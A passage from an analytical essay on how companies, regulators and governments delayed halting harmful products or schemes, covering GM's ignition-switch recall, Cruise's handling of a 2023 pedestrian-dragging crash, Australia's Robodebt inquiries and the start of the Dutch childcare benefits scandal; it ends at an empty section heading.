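The Executive Field Action Decision Committee, a group of senior executives, held the power to order a recall. GM's safety investigators brought cases to it. The switch went instead to committees that considered changes to cars in production, because engineers had classed a stalling engine as an annoyance for customers rather than a danger. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that this choice directly reduced the urgency of the work.

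The classification also helps reconcile two claims about cost. The Truth About Cars concluded that cost played a major part in the early decision to leave the switch alone. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the investigation had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. These claims can both be true, because engineers who thought the problem was only an annoyance could weigh it against the price of a new part without believing that they were trading safety against cost.

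It is harder to explain why they thought so. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, pointed out in a letter to Valukas that GM's recall committee had ordered a recall in 2004 over a different stalling fault. The company's most senior safety decision-makers already knew that a stall could be a safety defect.

In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars, but GM kept the old part number, so the two switches looked identical on paper. This hid the cause from GM's investigators when they later tried to work out why air bags were failing in older Cobalts but not in newer ones. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a June 2014 hearing, GM linked the air bag failures to the position of the ignition only in 2009, and took four more years to connect them to the switch itself. Without a known cause,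 the investigators had no repair to propose to the recall committee.

The company's habits made the delay worse. Staff at safety meetings would agree on a plan and then do nothing, which employees called the "GM nod". Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reported that some took no notes at critical safety meetings. Valukas wrote that trying to identify any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable", as quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014).

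GM's lawyers had a clearer view of the harm because they were settling claims from crashes in which air bags had not opened. Insurance Journal reported that they failed to act on warnings that juries might award punitive damages. In *Internal GM report shields top executives for cover-up of deadly car defects*, published by the partisan World Socialist Web Site, White (2014) noted that lower-level lawyers could approve a $5 million settlement in one case themselves. The general counsel, Michael Millikin, could therefore remain unaware of the pattern while his department paid to settle the claims.

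The family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, brought about the recall. An investigator working for the family took apart an old switch and a newer one and found that they differed, a comparison GM had not made in more than seven years of looking into the air bags. In April 2013 the family's lawyer questioned GM's switch engineer about the difference under oath. GM's recall committee first considered the matter on 17 December 2013, put off a decision, and ordered a recall on 31 January 2014. A week later GM reported a defect in 619,122 cars, according to NHTSA's (2014) settlement with the company. The recall soon grew to 2.6 million cars.

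When GM published the Valukas report, it acknowledged 13 deaths. Investigators have since linked the defective switches to more than 110 deaths, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts*. Until a fault is identified, the crashes it causes look like ordinary crashes. After this recall, GM sharply lowered its threshold for issuing others, and by mid-June 2014 it had announced its 39th recall of the year.

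### Why the road safety regulator did not step in

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) could have ordered a recall if it had investigated and found a defect. It declined to open an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010. By 2007 it had a state trooper's report linking failed air bags to the ignition switch and three crash investigations it had commissioned, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). One of those investigations, by Indiana University, cited GM's bulletin telling dealers that the switch could shut off the engine. NHTSA's investigators told the committee's staff that they did not know about the bulletin until after the recall.

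NHTSA turned down the 2007 proposal because owners complained no more often about these cars than about comparable models, as HeraldNet's *House panel* reported. Comparing complaint rates can reveal common faults but is poor at finding rare, deadly ones. Agency staff also misunderstood how newer air bags worked and did not see why the ignition's position mattered.

Republicans wrote the House report while a Democratic administration ran NHTSA, but the Department of Transportation's own Office of Inspector General supports the main criticism. It also testified that NHTSA favoured investigations most likely to end in a recall. That preference works against investigating unexplained failures, because nobody can say what a recall would fix until someone has investigated.

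### What Valukas covered

GM gave Valukas a more useful question than Merck gave Martin. Valukas told senators that GM had asked him to determine why the recall had taken so long (Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). His team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed over 41 million documents in about three months. GM dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five more. Valukas cleared Barra and Millikin and found no deliberate cover-up.

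Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat at the June 2014 hearing, objected that Valukas had named many people who failed to act but nobody in high leadership. She thought it was alarming, and no defence, that top executives might not have known about a defect that had killed more than a dozen people. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Tim Murphy, wanted to know whether GM's lawyers had withheld evidence in earlier lawsuits, a question the report did not settle. The Center for Auto Safety complained in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that Valukas had interviewed no one about the original 2001 decision to use the weaker switch. Jenner & Block, the firm he chaired, had worked for GM for years.

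### Cruise's driverless cars

Cruise ran its taxis under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars on the state's roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services. Either agency could suspend the permits it had issued, NHTSA could seek a recall, and Cruise could stop its own cars at any time.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

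The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents for the boards of Cruise and its GM parent companies. Cruise filed the firm's report with the Public Utilities Commission on 25 January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers found that at 3:45 a.m. on the night of the crash, Matt Wood, an engineering director, told a chat channel of 77 colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. This came up at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

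At 12:40 p.m., engineers and safety staff asked those leaders whether to ground the fleet until the company had a quick software fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because they judged that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", and Cruise counted the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles.

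However, it is hard to estimate a rate from a single event, and the engineers were concerned with what the software would do whenever someone ended up under a car. Vogt reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have kept driving for 100 feet or more while looking for a place to pull over. That was a reason to ground the fleet, since the next car might have dragged someone five times as far.

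### What Cruise showed regulators

By then Cruise's staff had briefed two of its regulators. They had planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and wait for questions. In a preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, had called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", but nobody mentioned it to NHTSA at 10:30 a.m. or to the DMV at 11:30. Wood played the video over a poor home internet connection. NHTSA's officials did not see all of it, and the DMV's officials probably missed the dragging too.

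At 3:30 p.m. Wood played the same video, without interruptions, to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. Cruise's staff again volunteered nothing, but these officials noticed the movement, asked for replays and questioned Wood about it. A Cruise employee who had never seen the video compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". The quality of a video call seems largely to explain why the city officials learned of the movement that day and the DMV did not.

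Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon but did not upload it for the DMV until 13 October. It relied largely on a paralegal who did not know about the dragging to draft its written crash reports to NHTSA, and the first two reports omitted it. The third included the dragging after GM pressed Cruise to add it.

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver. It said the crash raised doubts about whether the cars could respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement had made it harder to judge the cars' safety. The DMV had learned of the movement from another government agency.

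The power to halt a product for non-disclosure matters for any regulator that depends on a company's data. The FAA waited for evidence that the 737 MAX was dangerous, and Boeing held much of that evidence. In California, the regulator can halt a company's product because the company withheld such evidence.

Cruise and the DMV still disagreed about what had happened in the briefing. The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel could not tell from Wood's computer which version he had played, but thought it was probably the full one. When Cruise showed different footage on 13 October, a DMV official reportedly objected that it was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view, the format of the full video. This supports Cruise, but the account comes only from Cruise's side, because Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators.

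The DMV's order did not apply in Arizona or Texas, where Cruise also operated. On 27 October Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere to rebuild public trust, and that no new incident had prompted this. On 2 November it recalled the software in all 950 vehicles, saying that an update would have kept the car stationary in the 2 October crash. Vogt and West had known about the dragging for more than three weeks, so the loss of the California permits, not the crash, triggered the company's own halt. Cruise could stop at once because it ran every car itself, whereas GM had to persuade millions of owners to bring theirs in.

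Before Cruise could restart, the DMV also required it to explain the root cause, show that it had tested its changes, and account for why it had not shared complete data at first. Cruise never resumed driverless taxi service, and GM stopped funding the business in December 2024.

### Whom the reports spare

The warning interval depends heavily on who counts as the holder of formal power.

| Case | Holder | First documented warning to reach the holder | Halt | Interval |
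|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Merck | VIGOR results, March 2000 | Withdrawal, 30 September 2004 | 4 years 6 months |
| Vioxx | FDA | Advisers' meeting, February 2001 at the latest | Same | At least 3 years 7 months |
| GM | The company | Engineering file, November 2004 | Recall decision, 31 January 2014 | 9 years 2 months |
| GM | Its recall committee | First discussion, 17 December 2013 | Same | 45 days |
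| GM | NHTSA | Trooper's report and crash investigations, by 2007 | Same | About 7 years |
| Cruise | Chief executive and chief operating officer | Engineers' question, 3 October 2023 | Pause everywhere, by 27 October 2023 | 24 days |
| Cruise | California DMV | Briefing on the crash, 3 October 2023 | Suspension, 24 October 2023 | 21 days |

GM's recall committee took 45 days to act, which looks fairly prompt, but GM as a company took more than nine years. An investigator who asks what top managers knew, and when, will tend to arrive at the shorter figure, though the longer one was the one that mattered to the people driving the cars. Much of the difference came from how GM set up its committees and settlement limits, for which its senior managers were responsible.

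Lawyers hired by a company do obtain evidence that outsiders would struggle to get. Without Quinn Emanuel's report, the public might never have learned that Cruise's engineers raised the question of grounding the fleet. Quinn Emanuel and Valukas each took three months, far less than a typical public inquiry. Such lawyers' findings can also be harsh. Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership" and named the executives responsible. But Vogt had resigned in November 2023, and Cruise had removed much of its senior team by mid-December, so most of the criticism fell on people who had left.

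Quinn Emanuel's report was much less critical of GM, which owned about 79% of Cruise's holding company and was a joint client. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed this out the same month (Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*). The report quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but gave no names, quotations or documents for GM's part, even where GM had pressed Cruise to disclose the dragging. Cruise also blacked out much of the technical appendix, including the number of cameras on the car.

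The lawyers' instructions also limited what they examined. Cruise asked Quinn Emanuel about its dealings with regulators, and the firm treated the safety of the cars as outside its mandate. Its report of over 100 pages therefore gives little more than a paragraph to Cruise's refusal to ground the fleet, the most important decision in the case for a study of the power to halt. Luu, who summarised the report for a technical audience, thought the conduct it condemned was normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than at most large companies. If he is right, similar decisions elsewhere in the industry seldom become public, since few companies commission a report.

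Prosecutors, who can compel evidence, later went further than the lawyers the companies had hired in all three cases. Merck pleaded guilty in 2011 to promoting Vioxx for a use the FDA had not approved. The $950 million it paid also settled civil claims that it had misled people about the heart risk, which it did not admit. GM agreed in 2015 to forfeit $900 million over charges that it had concealed the switch defect from NHTSA, although Valukas had found no cover-up. Quinn Emanuel had found too little evidence that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, but in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors charged the companies but no executives, which may mean that the lawyers were right about what top executives knew, or only that such knowledge is very hard to prove.

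## A royal commission and an anti-corruption inquiry: Australia's Robodebt

Two inquiries into Australia's Robodebt scheme could compel evidence, a power the lawyers hired by Merck, GM and Cruise lacked. From 2015, the Australian government used Robodebt, an automated programme, to demand repayment of welfare benefits that many people had been entitled to keep. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023 and sent six names in a sealed chapter to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a standing body that investigates corruption in the federal government. The NACC (2026) published its findings about the six people on 11 March 2026.

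### Income averaging

An Australian's benefit depends on their earnings each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, while employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often the whole year. Robodebt compared the two records and asked recipients to explain any difference online. If someone did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes this method, known as income averaging.

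Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, assume that a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

- She earned 13 × $2,000 = $26,000 and correctly received 13 × $500 = $6,500 in benefits.
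- Averaging turns her pay into $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job.
- On that income her benefit should have been lower by ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight.
- The system therefore charges her 13 × $450 = $5,850, and a 10% penalty brings the demand to $6,435.

She owes nothing, but the government wants back almost everything it paid her. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. But people tend to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least, so a yearly average will usually overstate their income in those fortnights. Human Services had evidence of the problem before the launch. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023).

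Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They seldom used averaging, and when they did, it was usually with the recipient's agreement. The new plan was for about 867,000 reviews over three years, roughly 14 times the old rate, with promised savings of about $1.2 billion. Human Services had far too few staff to do these reviews by hand, so the savings depended on averaging.

### How the scheme won approval

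Human Services could not launch the scheme alone. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law and policy, its minister had to sponsor the proposal, and a Cabinet committee had to approve it as a budget measure. If averaging needed a change in the law, Parliament would have had to agree too.

Human Services staff described the idea to Social Services in October 2014, at informal meetings where nobody took minutes. Lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". On 16 January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, an official in the department, strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, against the plan. Social Services passed its objections to Human Services, so both departments knew of the legal problem before any minister approved the plan. Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in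 charge of the proposal, responded by removing references to averaging and the need for legislation from the draft brief to ministers.

Social Services got the warning about legislation back into the final brief, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February 2015. He could have rejected the plan, but he authorised the departments to develop it and agreed that they should work on the policy and legal changes it needed.

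On 26 February Wilson told Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services, that the government could not change how it calculated income without legislation. The next day Withnell told two Social Services officials, more than once, that there would be no averaging. He also took averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and added a statement that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that he knew averaging was still central to the plan and that he intended to mislead Social Services. Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, and its costings still assumed automatic averaging for everyone who failed to reply.

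Withnell's motives seem to have been ordinary. Many witnesses described Golightly as a bully, and few of her subordinates dared to bring her bad news. The NACC thought it most likely that she told Withnell to do something about Wilson's objection and that he, worn out, gave way "in favour of a quieter life". Senior officials also generally believed that a plan needing legislation was less likely to go ahead, because the government could not count on the Senate.

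On 25 March 2015 the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that approves budget measures, considered the plan as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. Its members could have refused it. Most had no reason to object, because the proposal included an assurance of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. But Morrison had reason to ask questions, because about five weeks earlier he had signed a brief warning that the plan needed legislation, and he was now sponsoring a version that supposedly needed none. The Royal Commission concluded that he failed to ask why and so allowed Cabinet to be misled.

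People with the power to block a project usually decide from a description of it, and Human Services changed the description without changing the project. The new description got the project past Social Services and the Cabinet committee, and it spared the government from asking Parliament for a law that would certainly have met opposition. Withnell's deception was more direct than Boeing's withholding of an awkward test result from the FAA, because he answered a specific objection by falsely saying that the problem had gone. Social Services knew the law better than he did, but it relied on Human Services to tell it what the system would do.

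Social Services had agreed to the scheme on the condition that the way income was calculated would not change, and it could have checked whether that condition was met. The Royal Commission concluded that Wilson avoided looking closely at how the scheme could work without averaging. It also found that she attended a meeting in March 2016 where a Human Services official showed slides disclosing that the scheme used averaging. A condition like the one Social Services set offers little protection unless someone checks that the finished system meets it.

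### Warnings after the launch, and a pause

Human Services tested the method on 2,600 people in 2015, and about 60% never responded. At that rate, most reviews in the full scheme would produce debts that were based on averaging and probably wrong. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary (its most senior official), but Golightly decided not to send it. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors that the process did not gather enough information to calculate debts properly. The scheme went ahead anyway, and from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week.

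By January 2017 the press had widely reported on people who had received false debts, and had reported a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, explaining why averaging gave wrong answers. That month Human Services paused the online system.

Campbell and Tudge both had the authority to make the pause last, or at least to press for that. Tudge instead made the system easier to use and added a manual step before it averaged anyone's income. The Royal Commission accepted that he felt bound by Cabinet's decision, but said he could still have investigated the basic flaws and taken them to a senior colleague. According to the NACC, the system resumed after the Ombudsman's report in April, but the Royal Commission found that the department suspended averaging from February to August,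 and only for people who had received a letter but not finished their review. In both accounts, averaging could restart without anyone having to show that it was lawful.

On 6 January Barry Jackson, the acting secretary, asked for legal advice on averaging, which Human Services had never obtained. The Royal Commission found that Campbell later told staff to stop work on his request because she feared the Ombudsman would learn that the scheme was unlawful. The NACC cleared her of corruption.

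The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Human Services had carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). It carried out another 928,751, or 81% of the total, under later versions of the scheme.

### The Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates how federal departments treat the public. The office can demand answers and publish findings but can't order a department to halt a program. It opened an investigation into Robodebt in January 2017, and on 19 February it asked Social Services for any legal advice on averaging.

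Staff there drafted a reply attaching two documents: the 2014 advice against averaging, and a document written in January 2017, after the investigation began, that supported averaging as a "last resort" without citing any law. The reply sent on 23 February included only the 2017 document. By then the Ombudsman's office had obtained the brief that Morrison signed, and it asked about the legislation the brief mentioned. On 1 March Social Services sent both documents and said that Human Services had since adjusted the process to give people a chance to correct the figures. This was untrue, because that chance had always been part of the plan.

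The NACC found that Wilson had probably removed the 2014 advice from the first reply or told someone else to, and that she intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, then assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme complied with the law. He did not know about the 2014 advice and did not ask whether any advice existed.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised technical faults but concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the legislation. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, which helped to protect a scheme the investigation could have ended.

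The deception may not fully explain this outcome. The NACC pointed to an appendix in the Ombudsman's draft report in which the office's staff correctly set out how averaging worked. The appendix was removed before publication, and nobody has explained why. The Royal Commission called Social Services' explanation uncompelling. The Ombudsman's office therefore had grounds to question the scheme's legality but chose not to do so publicly. It gave way again in March 2019, when Renée Leon, Campbell's successor at Human Services, told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain" and he deleted a section on legality from a follow-up report.

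### Decisions the department ignored

Anyone with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members could cancel that person's debt but had no power over the scheme. In 2016 and 2017 they set aside some debts based on averaging, and on 8 March 2017 one member ruled that averaging was unlawful because it was not enough evidence of a debt.

Human Services did not appeal. It fixed the individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal, whose ruling would have been harder to ignore. The tribunal also did not publish its first-level decisions, so most claimants and their lawyers never learned of them. GM's lawyers had handled the Cobalt crashes in a similar way, settling claims one at a time while the defect stayed in the cars.

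In mid-2018 Human Services referred one of these decisions to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft, delivered on 14 August 2018, concluded that the law did not permit averaging. Social Services paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and the commission found that the official responsible told neither the minister nor the secretary. Campbell, who had run Human Services when it built the scheme, was by then secretary of Social Services. The commission suggested that the official may have dithered because the advice would be awkward for Campbell.

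### Who ended it

Two claimants forced the government to answer the legal question. The first, Ms Masterton, sued in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019. Human Services tried to end the case by recalculating her debt to zero, which would have avoided a ruling. But the government's solicitors had to assess her claim, and on 27 March they advised that she had good prospects of winning. They also recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion on the whole scheme. Human Services took five months to send the request. Meanwhile, on 6 June, Deanna Amato brought a similar case.

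On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who could only advise, gave the opinion that averaged data could not establish a debt unless other evidence showed that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer reported. Leon received the opinion that day but did not give it to her minister, Stuart Robert, until 29 October, or to Social Services until 7 November. The commission saw no bad faith in this and suggested that the two departments' culture had discouraged people from passing on bad news. On 8 November Robert instructed Leon to stop using the tax data to raise debts, and on 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts from that data alone.

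The Federal Court made its order in *Amato* shortly afterwards. The government had settled the case after a barrister advised that it had no properly arguable defence. With the settlement, the court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

Robert made his announcement before the Federal Court made its order, so the dates do not support the 2023 government's claim that the scheme ended because the court found it unlawful. That government's party had been in opposition during Robodebt. In a statement reposted in RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*, Robert described himself as the minister who "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the scheme. He gave the instruction ten days after the commission says he received the opinion. But the solicitors had recommended that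 opinion in March, more than two months before his first recorded briefing on the case. The commission also found that he learned of their draft advice on 4 July.

Leon and Robert gave the commission different accounts of what followed. The Canberra Times' *Department head says she was told to double down* reported Leon's evidence that she advised Robert to end the scheme and apologise, and that he replied that the government would "double down". Robert denied it and said he acted as soon as he received the opinion, on 6 November, according to the Goulburn Post. The commission found that he probably did use the phrase, but meant that the government would look for other ways to recover debts.

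The Solicitor-General's opinion triggered the halt, although Clayton Utz had given Social Services much the same answer a year earlier and nothing had happened. The difference in 2019 was that Masterton and Amato were suing, so the government would have to defend averaging in front of a judge or give it up. Neither of them had any authority over the scheme, but their lawsuits gave them more power in practice than the Ombudsman or the tribunal had managed to use. Courts have also stopped benefits systems in the United States and the Netherlands.

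The court's order still made a return to averaging very difficult. Recipients began a class action on the day of Robert's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of it. The government then agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel $1.751 billion in debts. It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

| Holder of formal power | First documented warning | Time to the announcement of 19 November 2019 |
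|---|---|---|
| Social Services | Its own lawyers' advice, late 2014 | Nearly 5 years |
| Human Services | Objections from Social Services, January 2015 | 4 years 10 months |
| Morrison and later social services ministers | The brief signed on 20 February 2015 | 4 years 9 months |
| Leon | Government solicitors' draft, 27 March 2019 | Nearly 8 months |
| Robert, by the commission's finding | Told of that draft, 4 July 2019 | 4 and a half months |
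| Robert, by his own account | Solicitor-General's opinion, 6 November 2019 | 13 days |

Ministers had known since the turn of 2017 that the scheme was producing wrong debts. Former ministers have nevertheless said that the government stopped the programme when officials told it about the problems, which is roughly true of Robert's response to the final legal opinion but false for the government as a whole.

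### Where the two inquiries differ

| Person | Royal Commission, 2023 | NACC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withnell | Deliberately misled Cabinet | Deliberately misled Social Services, but may not have meant to mislead Cabinet |
| Wilson | Misled the Ombudsman, starting at a meeting on 16 January 2017 | Misled the Ombudsman, but not at that meeting |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
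| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer at Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the department's case in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Campbell | Knew that the proposal misled Cabinet; later blocked legal advice and a consultants' report | Not corrupt |
| Morrison | May have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | Not corrupt |

Part of the gap comes from the different questions the two bodies had to answer. The Royal Commission examined the whole scheme, while the NACC had to decide whether six people's conduct at particular moments met a statutory definition of corruption. The NACC also heard the witnesses again and reached its own view of them.

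Withnell testified that he had always thought averaging would be unlawful without new legislation, which would mean that he had knowingly misled Cabinet. The NACC doubted this admission because no document recorded the view and two close colleagues did not remember him expressing it. It thought those colleagues might have persuaded him by 26 February 2015 that no legislation was needed. But the line he drafted to reassure Social Services, that the assessment of income would not change, also went to the Cabinet committee. It is hard to see how the same words could be a deliberate deception of Social Services but possibly an honest statement to the committee.

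In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), the former prime minister claimed that the NACC had cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The NACC did find that he was not corrupt, and it accepted his evidence that he had never asked for a way around legislation. It also blamed the departments for his failure to see that their advice was misleading, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*. The Royal Commission thought he should have noticed the contradiction. The documents support the commission because he had signed the earlier brief, but they can't show what he understood when he read the later proposal.

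The NACC initially decided, in April 2024, to take no action on the six referrals. After complaints, its inspector found that the head of the NACC had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the decision, and the investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner.

### What compelled evidence showed

The Royal Commission issued 380 formal notices for information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. This evidence allowed it to compare successive drafts of the proposal and see where officials had deleted mentions of averaging. It also uncovered the unfinished Clayton Utz advice and a critical PricewaterhouseCoopers report that Human Services had paid for but never took delivery of. People who received false debts could not have learned any of this from their letters,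 which did not even explain how the department had calculated the amounts.

The NACC held private hearings over 35 days, and some witnesses changed their accounts when questioned under compulsion. Wilson had told the Royal Commission that she could not recall who removed the 2014 advice from the reply to the Ombudsman. When shown her own email approving the reply, she conceded that she had probably removed it. Withnell's account to the NACC contradicted the one he had given the Royal Commission, which helped persuade the NACC that both were false.

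The NACC's power to compel evidence also had limits. It demanded any record of an instruction to PricewaterhouseCoopers to drop its report, but none of the eight documents the firm produced contained such an instruction. If Campbell gave the instruction orally, as the Royal Commission believed, no demand for documents could retrieve it. Australian law also bars prosecutors from using what a witness tells the NACC against that witness in a criminal trial. Prosecutors therefore could not use the admissions that helped the NACC make its findings against Withnell and Wilson, and the NACC referred neither of them for prosecution.

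### What the recommendations changed

The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, but rejected Holmes's closing suggestion to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. Several recommendations address how officials got Robodebt past the people who could have stopped it. Cabinet proposals should state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point. Departments should finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. Officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and the tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions on benefits. According to the NACC, the recommendations on the budget process and the Ombudsman are now in force.

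The rule on Cabinet proposals might not have caught Withnell. Social Services officials who believed his assurance that averaging had been dropped could have decided that the 2014 advice no longer applied and left it out of the proposal. To catch him, someone would have had to inspect the system itself. The commission only asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and did not propose giving that body the power to order a halt.

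In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), published in March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government. In *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026), published the same day, The Greens cited an Ombudsman's report that, according to the party, found both agencies in breach of social security law for the past six years. If so, the breach began around the time Robodebt closed.

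## Parliamentary inquiries: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two claimants ended Robodebt by taking the government to court. Dutch parents also went to court, to challenge demands that they repay a whole year's childcare benefit because of a small error. The country's highest administrative court sided with the tax authority from at least 2011 until 2019. By then the authority had treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, most of them wrongly, and had driven many into poverty.

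The lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Tweede Kamer, investigated the scandal twice. A committee of its members questioned ministers and senior officials under oath for the house's report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). A second committee held a full parliamentary inquiry, the house's strongest investigative instrument, and presented its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. The Speaker said in the Tweede Kamer's *Toespraak Voorzitter* (2024) that the first committee mainly established what went wrong, while the second asked how and why it happened and why nobody had stepped in sooner.

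### How the tax authority chose whom to check

Since 2005, Dutch parents have been able to claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. Parents on lower incomes receive more. The tax authority's benefits department pays the benefit and reclaims overpayments, while the Ministry of Social Affairs makes the policy.

In spring 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected housing and health benefits using false addresses. The department responded by checking more claims before paying them. It used a risk classification model to flag suspicious claims, which staff then checked by hand. The model was trained on past correct and incorrect claims to learn which of several dozen indicators were associated with errors. One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using this indicator was discriminatory,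 and found that the practice had lasted from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

A model trained this way also reproduces the judgement of whoever sorted the examples. If staff had marked claims as incorrect because of a missing signature, the model would have learned to flag people likely to leave one out.

In summer 2013 the tax authority's managers also set up a team called CAF to find people who organised benefit fraud. When the team suspected a childcare agency, the department could stop payments to every parent who used it before examining any family's case. Managers assumed that 80% of these parents were in the wrong and 20% were not, but had no data to support this. In a case called CAF 11, the department stopped the benefits of 232 families in 2014. By the managers' own assumption, about 46 of them had done nothing wrong. Investigators concluded that the agency had not committed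 fraud.

The department had a financial reason to find errors. It received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered the same amount every year by reducing unjustified benefit payments, and its managers worked to that target until 2019.

### From small errors to large debts

If parents could not show that they had paid their full share, or a document lacked a signature, the department set their benefit for the whole year to zero and demanded back the money, which most had already spent on childcare. The Tweede Kamer committee called this the "all-or-nothing" approach.

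In one case that reached the Council of State, the highest administrative court, in 2018, a parent had failed to pay €190 of €17,062 in childcare costs. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed the entire benefit, about 90 times the 1.1% that a proportional rule would have required. Because the poorest parents received the largest benefits, they usually faced the largest debts.

Parents who could not pay could ask for instalments that suited their income, and after two years the authority would stop collecting the rest. But it refused this arrangement to anyone it accused of "intent or gross negligence". They had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, so a debt of €15,000 meant €625 a month, and the authority could seize a car or force the sale of a home. Between 2012 and 2019 it applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. The government later judged from a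 sample that 94% of these decisions were unjustified by its current standards. In a memo of February 2016, officials proposed giving the label automatically to parents who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests quickly. When the committee finished its report, nobody had established whether the department had done so.

### The benefits department's own decision

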